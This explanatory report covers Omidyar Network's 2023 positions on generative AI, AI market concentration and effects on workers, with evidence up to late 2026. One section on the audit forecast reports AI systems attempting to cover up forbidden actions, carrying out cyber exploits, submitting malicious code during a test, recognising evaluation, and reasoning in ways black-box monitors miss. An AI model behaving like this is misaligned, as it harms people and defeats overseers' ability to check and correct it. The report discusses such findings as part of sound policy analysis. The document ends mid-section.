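# Omidyar Network's 2023 approach to generative AI, market concentration and workers

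## What Omidyar Network said about generative AI in 2023

Omidyar Network is a philanthropic investment firm that gives grants to nonprofits and invests in companies for social ends. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam set it up in 2004 and still finance it. It consists of a charitable foundation and a limited liability company, which can invest in start-ups and fund advocacy groups that are not public charities. Omidyar Network's *How We Invest* reports that the organisation has committed more than $1.94 billion since its founding, including about $1.12 billion in grants and $739 million in for-profit investments. Mike Kubzansky joined in 2013 and became chief executive in March 2018, according to the Aspen Institute's *Foundation Presidents Roundtable featuring Mike Kubzansky*. He held the post throughout 2023. Michele Jawando, a lawyer and former Google executive, succeeded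 him in the spring of 2026. She was a senior vice president in 2023 and wrote about AI for the organisation that year.

Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request. Most of these products are built on a foundation model, a large, costly, general-purpose model that companies use as the base for many products. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that studies the power of technology companies, notes that the European Union's AI Act uses a related term, "general purpose AI", to emphasise that these models have no fixed use and that developers can tune them for particular settings. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run the models. Developers often rent it as a cloud service. Antitrust means law and enforcement against monopoly abuse and against mergers or agreements that reduce competition.

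Omidyar Network set out its view of generative AI in a few short texts between September and early December 2023. The first was a position paper, *Bending Generative AI’s Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future*, which Omidyar Network (2023) called "recently released" in a post of 29 September. In late September it also convened a panel on AI and work at Code, a technology conference in California. On 1 November it joined nine other foundations in pledging more than $200 million for public-interest work on AI.

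On 17 November, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ten days later he was back in the job, as Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* recounts. Omidyar Network's statement, *Open AI saga raises important questions about the future of generative AI*, dates from the days in between, when Altman might still have gone to Microsoft. Anamitra Deb, the managing director for responsible technology, signed it, so its arguments are not in Kubzansky's own words. On 5 December, Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million of funding.

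### The position paper

The paper is five pages long, including the cover, and is mostly a statement of values with a few promises. Omidyar Network says it had engaged "hundreds of experts and practitioners", from chief scientists to artists, but names none of them. It believes that generative AI should benefit society and that people should not have to adapt themselves to the technology. The paper then sets out three principles.

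Under "Inclusive Participation and Connection", Omidyar Network holds that many kinds of people should help decide what generative AI becomes, and also "what it must never become". It says power over technology should not sit "in the hands of a few, whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy", but does not mention that its own founder is wealthy. It argues that things will change only when people with different lives and perspectives help design, deploy and monitor these systems. Omidyar Network expects the harms to fall hardest on communities of color, emerging economies and young people, and it worries that generative AI will deepen loneliness. It commits to building coalitions and fostering uses of the technology that strengthen human relationships.

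This reasoning is incomplete because participation disperses power only where participants can block or change something, and the paper does not specify what power they would have. A company can invite a wide range of people to comment on a model and then ignore them, and their presence doesn't change who owns the chips or the cloud.

"Augmented Human Capability" concerns work. Omidyar Network hopes that generative AI will help people do more and do it better, without "wholesale replacement of jobs, industries, or human judgment". It promises to "reckon with" the effects on employment, so that productivity gains reach workers, consumers and communities as well as shareholders. The paper sets no targets and names no policies for achieving this. The September panel discussed the subject further, and its speakers included a union official.

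The most concrete material comes under "Regulation and Innovation". Omidyar Network starts from the complaint that digital technology outruns law, so that societies end up dealing with harms after the damage is done. It points to nuclear technology and biomedicine as complex fields that policymakers, regulators and business leaders have managed to govern. It wants government and industry to build accountability systems that prevent severe harms, settle who is liable, create public alternatives and give injured people some redress. Its own promises are:

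- to work with others on broad governance and "checks on power", through legislation, regulation, national frameworks and standards;
- to pay for expertise in civil society, for example new methods of impact assessment and the technical ability to audit AI systems;
- to support alternatives such as public options (publicly provided services that people can use alongside private ones) and open-source infrastructure;
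- to use its for-profit arm to invest in companies that turn the technology to public ends.

The web version, Omidyar Network's *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Tech Future*, puts these promises under their own heading, which suits them better because they serve all three principles. The last three promises are the ones an outsider could check later by looking at where the money went.

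The paper contains no antitrust programme, and the words "antitrust" and "competition" do not appear in it. The closest phrase is "checks on power". The organisation did have some interest in the subject, since the paper links to a 2020 Omidyar Network paper on platforms and power. The argument about AI markets appears in later texts. In November Deb objected to AI start-ups' dependence on a few large companies, and in December competition was one of the headings in the funding plan.

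### Known harms first

In September, Omidyar Network's position paper listed bias in automated decisions, disinformation, the elimination of occupations and industries, and bioweapons together in one sentence as "current and extreme harms", without ranking them. It added that even experts disagree about which priorities are urgent. Jawando repeated the pairing of current and extreme harms on 1 November, when welcoming the joint pledge in Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023).

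Deb's statement, about three weeks later, does put current harms ahead of long-term ones. Deb describes two camps among people who want some regulation of AI. The first thinks AI might end humanity and, by Deb's account, wants governance to deal "solely" with long-term harms. The second, mostly researchers and civil society groups, works on harms that are already here, from biased algorithms to financial scams. Deb argues that people cannot guard against the long-term risks "without first confronting the known harms". The word "solely" makes the first camp rather easy to reject, since a person can fear extinction and still want a law against scams. Deb's "first" also makes progress on bias and fraud a precondition for progress on catastrophe, but Deb doesn't explain why one would depend on the other. Deb ends by urging readers to reject "an either/or mindset".

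Axios' *Scoop*, a news item of 5 December, described the $30 million as an investment "to prioritize immediate AI risks over existential AI risks". Omidyar Network's own announcement that day does not rank the two. Axios also reported that the organisation had commissioned focus groups in the autumn, run by the consultancy FGS Global, to help it decide which projects to put first. The feedback was that harms such as "racial bias, deepfakes and protecting IP" should come before existential risk.

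These groups are weak evidence because Axios does not report how many people took part, who they were or what the moderators asked.

Omidyar Network disclosed more about a separate exercise a year later. *How do we make the case for digital technology* (2025) gives the dates and make-up of the December 2024 focus groups, including one session with Democratic policy staff in Washington and one with Republicans. Even a well-documented focus group can only show which dangers people find pressing, not whether work on those dangers prepares anyone for the others.

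There is a serious case that learning to audit AI for bias does not prepare a society to detect loss of control, in which a capable system pursues ends its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. An auditor can test for bias from outputs alone, by submitting pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. Loss of control may leave no such trace until late. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) at the AI company Anthropic, reports a growing concern in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that "black-box" checks, which rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning, will catch less as models improve, because more of the thinking happens internally. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its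 reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If that trend continues, a society could become very good at auditing for bias while relying on checks that fail to detect loss of control, the more dangerous problem.

The best reply is that some harms that lay in the future in 2023 have now happened. Lindsey lists things that Claude and other AI systems have already done, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers can study loss of control using existing models. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind chose to do this, and the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes its work as testable tasks on today's models that stand in for critical safety problems. Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being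 tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one influence on Nanda.

In Omidyar Network's *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023), Jawando argued that philanthropy should fund outside model evaluation, algorithmic audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, so that companies are not the only judges of their own tools. Deb proposed that the boards of generative AI companies publish their safety commitments and let civil society audit them. An auditor with staff, legal standing and access to a model can check for both bias and deception.

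This reply supports a weaker claim than Deb's. It shows that work on present systems can help with future ones, and that the two kinds of risk involve some of the same mechanisms. It gives no reason to deal with bias and scams first, and an auditor who took "first" literally might never buy the tools that Lindsey thinks are becoming necessary.

### The two-to-three-year forecast

Omidyar Network's position paper opens by saying that "we have only two to three years" before the models become too sophisticated, and the technology too embedded, "to track, manage, audit, or inspect". It attributes this estimate to "most accounts" but cites none of them. Counted from September 2023, that period ended by September 2026.

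The forecast assumes that people could audit these systems in 2023, which was doubtful at the time. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) had already concluded that existing audit procedures failed to meet the challenges of large language models, the text-producing kind of foundation model. These models show abilities nobody planned, and users can adapt them to many tasks. Audit methods were therefore already lacking in 2023, so some of what looks like decline by 2026 was there from the beginning.

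In late 2026, outsiders could still audit the most capable models and find alarming behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in October that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests that July. Anthropic's interpretability researchers later investigated this incident, among others.

In September 2026, Anthropic opened *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by admitting that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. It estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It also announced a voluntary plan to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026), in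 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was still writing of a "quest" for embedded evaluators.

Researchers had made progress on inspection in the strict sense, reading a model's workings, but had not achieved its original aim. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and six other colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Researchers were having more success translating internal activity into readable text. Anthropic was running monitors based on such tools, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

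Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, because auditing and inspection were both possible after the window closed, and some of the tools were better than anything available in 2023. Models did become harder to check from their outputs, as Omidyar Network predicted. The claim about embeddedness can't be scored because Omidyar Network never said how embedded would be too embedded. The image of a closing window also obscures the difference between the scientific obstacles in late 2026, which no law could remove on a schedule, and those that depended on whether a company let outsiders in, which a government can change in any year.

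## Market concentration: the argument, the remedies and the evidence

Omidyar Network's argument about AI markets takes up only a few sentences of the statement on the OpenAI crisis. Deb objects that AI start-ups are "completely dependent" on a few large technology companies for "cash, cloud, compute, and market distribution", and wants influence over AI to be "in the hands of the many, not the few".

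### The dependence argument

The argument is that a start-up needs investors, rented chips and a route to customers to build a foundation model, and in 2023 a few companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied much of all three. A supplier that can withhold these things can influence what the start-up builds. If most start-ups rely on the same suppliers, those suppliers end up making the decisions about the technology and collecting the profits from it.

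Deb doesn't explain how dependence leads to influence, and it doesn't always do so. A bakery depends on its electricity company, for example, but that company has no say in the bread. Large cloud companies are in a different position because they also build AI models of their own. *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a filing by the AI Now Institute to the US Federal Trade Commission, explains that when chips are short, a cloud company has an incentive to reserve them for its own models or for those of companies it has invested in.

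The OpenAI crisis is mixed evidence for the argument's missing step, from dependence to control. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for cloud services and much of its money, yet its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, so dependence had not given Microsoft control of the board. But the board then came under pressure because Altman and many colleagues might move to Microsoft.

The argument grew out of earlier work on platforms. Omidyar Network's *Unchecked Power* (2020), which is about companies such as Google and Facebook, also starts with infrastructure that other businesses depend on. It attributes disinformation, surveillance and the squeeze on rivals to unchecked power. Its remedies include antitrust action to reverse past mergers, privacy law, sustained public oversight and interoperability rules requiring platforms to let rival services connect to them.

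In 2020 Omidyar Network attributed platform dominance to consumer data and network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people join. But a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up. If AI markets concentrate, the cause must be different, and Deb doesn't give one.

### Why AI markets might concentrate

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, supply the economics. A developer pays for compute, data and skilled staff before it has a single user. They cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Serving one more user then costs comparatively little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows:

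average cost per user = (fixed cost ÷ number of users) + running cost per user

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 per user to run for a year. A large developer with 100 million users spends $15 per user, of which $10 is for training and $5 for running the model. A small developer with 5 million users spends $205 per user on a model of the same quality, of which $200 is for training.

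The small developer could instead train a weaker model for $50 million. Its average cost would then also fall to $15, and it could compete for customers who don't need the best model. Vipra and Korinek expected this pattern, with a few firms at the frontier and intense competition behind it. They describe the frontier as tending towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. A second frontier developer in the example would spend another billion dollars to duplicate the first one's model, but without a competitor the first could charge what it liked.

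A newcomer may need more than money to enter the market. The supply chain for advanced chips has several bottlenecks, and experienced engineers are scarce. Text on the open internet is finite, while large technology companies control most of the searches, emails, videos and documents that people produce online.

Vertical integration, in which one firm owns or controls several stages of production, can widen the gap. A developer that owns its cloud gets compute at cost, while a start-up pays the market price. Google trained models on chips of its own design and put them into Gmail and its office software. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of the earlier paper, warns that Microsoft, which was by then developing competing models, could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. It also notes that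 integration can benefit customers, since a single firm adds one profit margin where two firms would add two.

How many frontier developers can survive depends on whether training costs or revenue grows faster. Suppose developers together earn $4 billion more from customers than they spend serving them. If each developer must spend $1 billion on training, the market has room for four. If training rises to $3 billion each and that $4 billion does not change, the market has room for one. If it also triples, to $12 billion, there is room for four again. Korinek and Vipra did not think anyone could tell whether training costs or revenue would grow faster.

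### How the remedies would work

Deb's statement proposes only one specific remedy, the audit of boards' safety commitments. The position paper proposes public options and open-source infrastructure. Antitrust comes from the 2020 paper and from Omidyar Network's competition programme, which supports groups pressing for new laws and tougher enforcement in Washington, the US states and Europe. These remedies address different parts of the cost problem.

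Antitrust enforcement mainly addresses integration. An authority can block a merger, forbid an exclusive cloud contract or bar cloud companies from investing in model developers. It can't reduce the cost of training a model, and if it split a large developer in two, both halves would have to pay that cost. Vipra and Korinek therefore treat break-ups as a last resort. Companies can also get much of what they want from a merger without merging. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, a deal that Korinek and Vipra describe as an acquisition by proxy.

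Some of the 2020 remedies are less suited to generative AI. Interoperability would let people on a new social network reach friends on the old one, but chatbot users have little need for that. However, Korinek and Vipra see a use for common technical standards that would help business customers switch from one model to another.

A public option reduces the cost of entry. If a public computing centre covered 90% of the small developer's training bill, the developer's average cost would fall from $205 to $25. But developers need computing for more than training. Researchers trained BLOOM, an early open model, on a supercomputer funded by the French government, but Vipra and Myers West note that BLOOM still had a revenue-sharing agreement with Amazon for use of its cloud.

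Open-source models spare newcomers the cost of training their own. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download and adapt them. ("Open-weight" is a more exact term when the training data and code stay private.) Users still need chips to run the models. Vipra and Myers West objected in 2023 that most open-source work adapted models trained with large companies' resources. The supply also depends on developers being willing to give away models that are expensive to make. Meta could afford to release its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, but it could decide to stop.

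Audits don't address costs or ownership. They limit what a powerful company can do unobserved, which addresses part of Deb's worry about decisions but not the one about profits. They may even strengthen the largest firms, because compliance is another fixed cost. A $20 million compliance bill would add 20 cents per user for the large developer in the example and $4 per user for the small one.

### What happened after 2023

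GPT-4 had a clear lead when Vipra and Korinek wrote in September 2023. By November 2024, they counted 16 laboratories whose models had passed the original GPT-4, and they called the competition "fierce". They relied on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request. The top two models were 37 points apart, which means users would prefer the leader's answer only about 55% of the time. By the same formula, the leader would beat Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 about 60% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

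This is strong evidence against the prediction of a runaway leader, but weaker evidence that the market will stay open. Korinek and Vipra report that prices barely covered running costs. In the example above, a developer that charged $6 for a model costing $5 to run would need a billion users to recover its training costs. Digital platforms went through similar years of losses before competitors dropped out and one or a few platforms became dominant.

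They also describe a feedback loop in which the lab with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads suggests that AI now contributes enough for the loop to matter, though rivals with similar models would benefit too.

Customers have so far avoided committing to one supplier. For *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) surveyed 323 people, many of them senior managers, about generative AI in their organisations. Of those who answered the question about models, 80.4% said their organisation used more than one. The figure for cloud providers was 47.4%, which fits the view that switching is harder further up the supply chain.

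The sample is poor because the researchers recruited through a Harvard institute's mailing list and only 0.5% of the people on it responded. Three of the four authors had advised technology firms on antitrust, including Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI, and Farronato joined an Anthropic advisory council after they had collected the data. The more basic problem is that using several AI products protects a customer against a price rise but does little to spread power in the way Deb wanted. The most commonly reported combinations drew on ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude and Gemini, all made by Microsoft, Google or companies in which Microsoft, Google or Amazon has invested.

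The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds that developers compete in the market for AI models but that the markets for inputs to those models are concentrated. Its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and that a quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%. Eight developers offered the best performance available at some price point, up from two about three years earlier, and they seldom held that position for more than a few months. The OECD credits open-source development with lowering entry costs and putting pressure on prices.

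The markets for AI inputs look different. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main AI chips, at 90%, but that figure is for 2023, so it doesn't show how far the cloud companies' own chips had cut into Nvidia's share by late 2026.

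Cloud figures are more recent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 61% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. For the third quarter of 2026, Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports shares of 26%, 19% and 16% from the same research firm, which again add up to 61%. Over those three years the quarterly market grew from $68 billion to $168 billion, so the three companies kept their share of a market that had more than doubled. (The OECD gives them 74% for 2023, from other research, so its figure doesn't belong in this series.)

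Two AI developers also entered the top ten for the first time: SpaceX, which had bought xAI, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%. Anthropic was one of the start-ups that depended on large cloud companies in 2023, and three years later it was selling cloud services itself. But the ranking measures customers' spending and doesn't show who owns the machines behind Anthropic's sales. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that the market would consolidate.

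Deb's premise is therefore fairly well supported if the word "completely" is removed. The conclusion is harder to judge because none of this research measures influence. Shares of spending can't show whether a laboratory ever delayed a product, dropped a line of research or signed a worse contract because a backer wanted it to.

### The Google search remedy

In September 2025, a US federal court considered competition from AI when deciding what Google must change after acting as an illegal monopolist in search. In a response Omidyar Network (2025) published on 3 September, Kubzansky complained that the court had softened the remedy because it saw AI as a potential source of competition. He argued that the decision would strengthen Google, which could use its engineers, data, computing power and advertising business to "extend yesterday's illegal dominance in search into tomorrow's AI market".

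The court's point and Kubzansky's can both be true, because chatbots can take questions away from Google's search engine while Google becomes one of the strongest chatbot companies. Kubzansky bases his argument on the inputs and distribution that worry the OECD, while the court focuses on competition among models.

The evidence only partly supports Kubzansky. Asoni and colleagues point out that Google would have looked like the clear leader in AI during the 2010s, because it had its own cloud and plenty of data and had helped invent the design behind today's language models. OpenAI still overtook it. But Google's share of cloud spending rose from 13% to 16% in the year after the ruling, the largest gain among the big three providers. That fits his prediction that Google would grow stronger, though it doesn't show that a tougher search remedy would have prevented the gain.

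Kubzansky called for "structural solutions" and comprehensive legislation without saying what either should contain.

### Competition and slowing down

Some people who fear dangerous AI, however, see more competition as part of the problem, because a company that pauses to test a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Vipra and Korinek take this concern seriously enough to say that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition.

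Omidyar Network had already made a similar point about privacy in 2020, when it warned that breaking up social networks without strong privacy law might start a "race to the bottom", with more companies competing to collect personal data. Deb's statement doesn't apply that warning to AI safety. In its competition programme, by contrast, Omidyar Network says that the smaller technology companies it works with share an interest in "winning" the AI race.

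Concentration has safety risks of its own. Vipra and Korinek argue that a few firms with monopoly profits could afford to build more powerful models sooner. Such firms would also have more money to lobby against safety rules.

Antitrust law may make it harder for companies to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a case that four paying subscribers filed in California on 18 September 2026. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers allege that this amounted to an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

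The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. Yet the complaint cites a July 2026 statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If those employees are right, competition prevents companies from slowing down alone. Amodei foresaw the legal difficulty and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek had suggested that competition regulators state clearly which safety agreements they would permit, since agreements to reduce environmental harm had sometimes faced problems under competition law.

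Public rules offer a way around the conflict. If a law required every developer to pass the same safety tests before releasing a model, they would not need a private agreement. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Vipra and Korinek likewise recommend keeping the market open to newcomers and holding the leading developers to safety standards like those governments set for public utilities. This approach also fits the position of Omidyar Network, which called for legislation from the start.

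This reply holds only where the law applies. The OECD finds that developers in the United States or China make the overwhelming majority of leading models, so an American law would not cover much of the competition. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because nobody can recall one after others have downloaded it. Korinek and Vipra recommend open-source development as a remedy for concentration, but they concede that releasing models this way would no longer be feasible if the models posed severe safety risks.

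## Workers: augmentation, a say in deployment and shared gains

The remedies for concentration affect which companies sell AI and at what price, but they don't determine what employers do with it. In its 2023 texts, Omidyar Network makes three claims about AI in the workplace: generative AI should augment workers, extending what they can do instead of replacing them; workers should help decide how employers deploy it; and the productivity gains should not all go to shareholders.

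Augmentation, a say in deployment and shared gains could each happen without the others. A union might accept large job cuts in return for generous severance pay, which would give workers a say and a share of the gains but cost them their jobs. A company might choose a helpful tool without consulting its staff, keep them all employed and keep all the profit.

The claims also call for action by different people. For augmentation, developers have to design tools that make a worker's skill more useful, and employers have to want them. Governments can encourage both through the technology they fund and buy. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) summarises a group of economists' case for this. The economists describe useful tools for teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants, but worry that business habits and incentives favour tools that replace workers. Workers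 can get a say in deployment through a willing employer, a union contract, a law or pressure from investors. To spread the gains, unions can bargain over pay and hours, and governments can tax profits. Omidyar Network's position paper links generative AI to the organisation's existing work on worker power (workers' ability to shape their jobs and their share of the gains).

### Cranes and looms

On a panel at the Code conference in September 2023, Roy Bahat, the head of the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta, distinguished tools that replace people from tools that augment them. He said a loom "replaces a human being", while a crane does something that people could not do "even given infinite time". He wanted generative AI to be like the crane. Omidyar Network's account of the panel adds that people should be "clear-eyed" about major replacement effects.

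History supports the warning about looms. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), the power loom let British cotton manufacturers produce far more cloth and earn higher profits in the early 1800s, while weavers' pay fell sharply and did not recover for decades.

The test is harder to apply to a modern job. In customer support by chat, for example, an AI tool might search the company's manuals and draft a reply, which the agent corrects and sends. Strictly speaking, the tool is a loom, because the agent could have found the answer unaided. Most generative AI would also fail the test, because people can write letters and computer code themselves if they have enough time. But a new agent who can now answer questions that used to require an experienced one would probably call the tool a crane.

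Now suppose 100 agents each answer 40 questions a day and the tool raises this to 50. The company needs only 80 agents to answer the same 4,000 questions, so the tool can augment the agents who stay while removing the need for the other 20. The company could also keep all 100 on a four-day week at the same pay and still answer as many questions as before. If better service attracts 5,000 questions a day, it needs all 100. The software is the same in each case, so the outcome depends on customer demand and the employer's decision.

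Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, spoke on the same panel about who should influence that decision. Ballantyne called unions a "countervailing force" that balances workers' well-being against the rush of new technology, and compared generative AI to electricity. At the turn of the 20th century, workers installed power lines and banded together to demand safety regulations. Ballantyne thought workers should do the same with AI.

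The comparison works well for dangers such as intrusive monitoring or an unsafe pace of work. It is less helpful for the replacement of workers, because a safety rule can make a job less dangerous without affecting whether the employer still needs someone to do it. Ballantyne seems to have seen this gap, and also called for rethinking safety nets quickly.

The third panellist, Tolga Kurtoglu, chief executive of LeapAI and a member of Omidyar Network's board, argued that regulators should start with familiar problems such as privacy instead of waiting to understand everything.

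### A seat at the table

The AFL-CIO is a federation of 60 American unions, which together represented 12.5 million workers in 2023. Its Technology Institute was among the first groups funded by Omidyar Network's generative AI programme. Axios reported that the grant would help the institute bring more stories about workers' experiences of AI to Congress and state legislatures. Ballantyne also argued for consultation on practical grounds, saying that workers can quickly tell designers which systems will make a job easier and which will "require workarounds".

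On 11 December 2023 the AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) promised to teach union leaders and workers about AI, bring them together with its developers at "labor summits", and work with the federation on public policy for training. The learning sessions were due to begin that winter, and workshops for particular occupations would run until 2026. At the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he could not say "that AI won't displace some jobs", according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

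The announcement lets workers give feedback but gives them no right to delay or refuse a product. It also sets no measure of success, so it offers no way to tell whether a comment at a summit changed what Microsoft built.

The partnership's neutrality framework may matter more, because a union can bargain for terms that bind the employer, while people invited to a summit cannot. Microsoft agreed to stay neutral if workers tried to join an AFL-CIO union. CHRO Association's *Microsoft AFL-CIO AI Partnership* called this perhaps the broadest such pledge by a major American company. At ZeniMax, a games company that Microsoft owns, 376 union members won a tentative agreement with six principles for the use of AI, according to People's World's *Early victory on the AI front*. They won it through contract bargaining under an earlier neutrality agreement with a different union body, not through the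 partnership.

Kubzansky tried another approach in 2024, when Omidyar Network and two other foundations bought a small stake in Anthropic. He told ImpactAlpha, in *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, that their main request was for workers to "have a seat at the table" when companies deploy AI. He imagined a toolkit of good practices that Anthropic could give its customers. He conceded that AI would "undoubtedly make jobs redundant" in some cases, but said it might make low-paid jobs more valuable and better paid in others.

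This admission is compatible with the position paper, which opposed only "wholesale" replacement. The method is weak because the customers who buy Anthropic's software decide what happens to their own staff, and they could ignore a toolkit. Kubzansky said the investors were "under no illusions" about their influence.

### Jobs since 2022

In a July 2025 statement on the White House's AI plan, Omidyar Network (2025) warned that a rush to build data centres might "exacerbate labor displacement", citing AI companies' own predictions. Payroll records are a better guide than these predictions to how much displacement has happened so far.

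*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American figures, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far AI could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The most exposed occupations therefore employed about 19% fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace with the others.

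Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies had hired fewer beginners but had not dismissed more of them. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into those that automate a task and those that help a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell where automating uses were common, but did not fall in the same way where helping uses were common. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where helping uses were common. Bahat's distinction between cranes and looms therefore seems to reflect a real difference when it describes how people use a tool.

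None of this proves that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers allowed for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. The most serious problem is that between 2022 and 2024 the ADP records showed a gap of 13 points, while a large government survey showed only 2, which could be chance.

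Studies of the whole labour market found little disruption. Yale's Budget Lab tracked the mix of American occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found broad stability, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching.

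These results and the ADP figures can both be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a sharp fall in their hiring barely changes the total. And a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

To connect the decline to AI, researchers need to know which firms use it. Two Danish teams have this information, but their findings differ. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records up to December 2024. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its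 own earlier growth. By late 2025, these firms employed about 11% fewer people than their trend implied, relative to firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which had cut back on hiring.

The extra year of data explains only some of the disagreement, because Bonin and colleagues found a 6% gap after just two years. They also caution that a firm may adopt AI and hire less as parts of the same plan, in which case AI would not be the cause.

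The same caution applies to a more positive American result. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, in a sample of more than 21,000 firms, heavy spenders on AI increased their headcount by about 10% over two years and their entry-level headcount by 12%. But the firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than the others and were more likely to have venture capital. Kharazian works for Ramp, whose spending data the study used.

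By mid-2026, the wholesale replacement of workers that Omidyar Network feared had not happened. A fall in the hiring of beginners is harder to dismiss. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had also dropped more in occupations exposed to AI. How much of that fall AI caused remains uncertain.

### Who has received the gains

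Workers' pay has hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings above 2%, even among people who used chatbots daily and reported large productivity gains. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks for the same employer. Bonin and colleagues found no change in wages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, though their data exclude bonuses and shares.

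In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely to change occupation. Those who did were an exception, as their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to raise the average.

Shareholders did not necessarily take all the gains. About half of the Danish firms in the study by Bonin and colleagues said AI had not yet been profitable, and some of the benefit may have reached customers. But productivity gains have so far not raised pay on their own, which strengthens Omidyar Network's case for acting on how those gains are shared.

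### Whether a say changes the outcome

Germany offers the best evidence on consultation because employees there can elect a works council, a committee with legal rights over matters such as dismissals and working hours. If the council vetoes a dismissal, the employer must go to court to overrule it. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studied plants that installed their first industrial robots between 2015 and 2018. It compared workers at these plants with similar workers elsewhere, separately for plants with and without a council.

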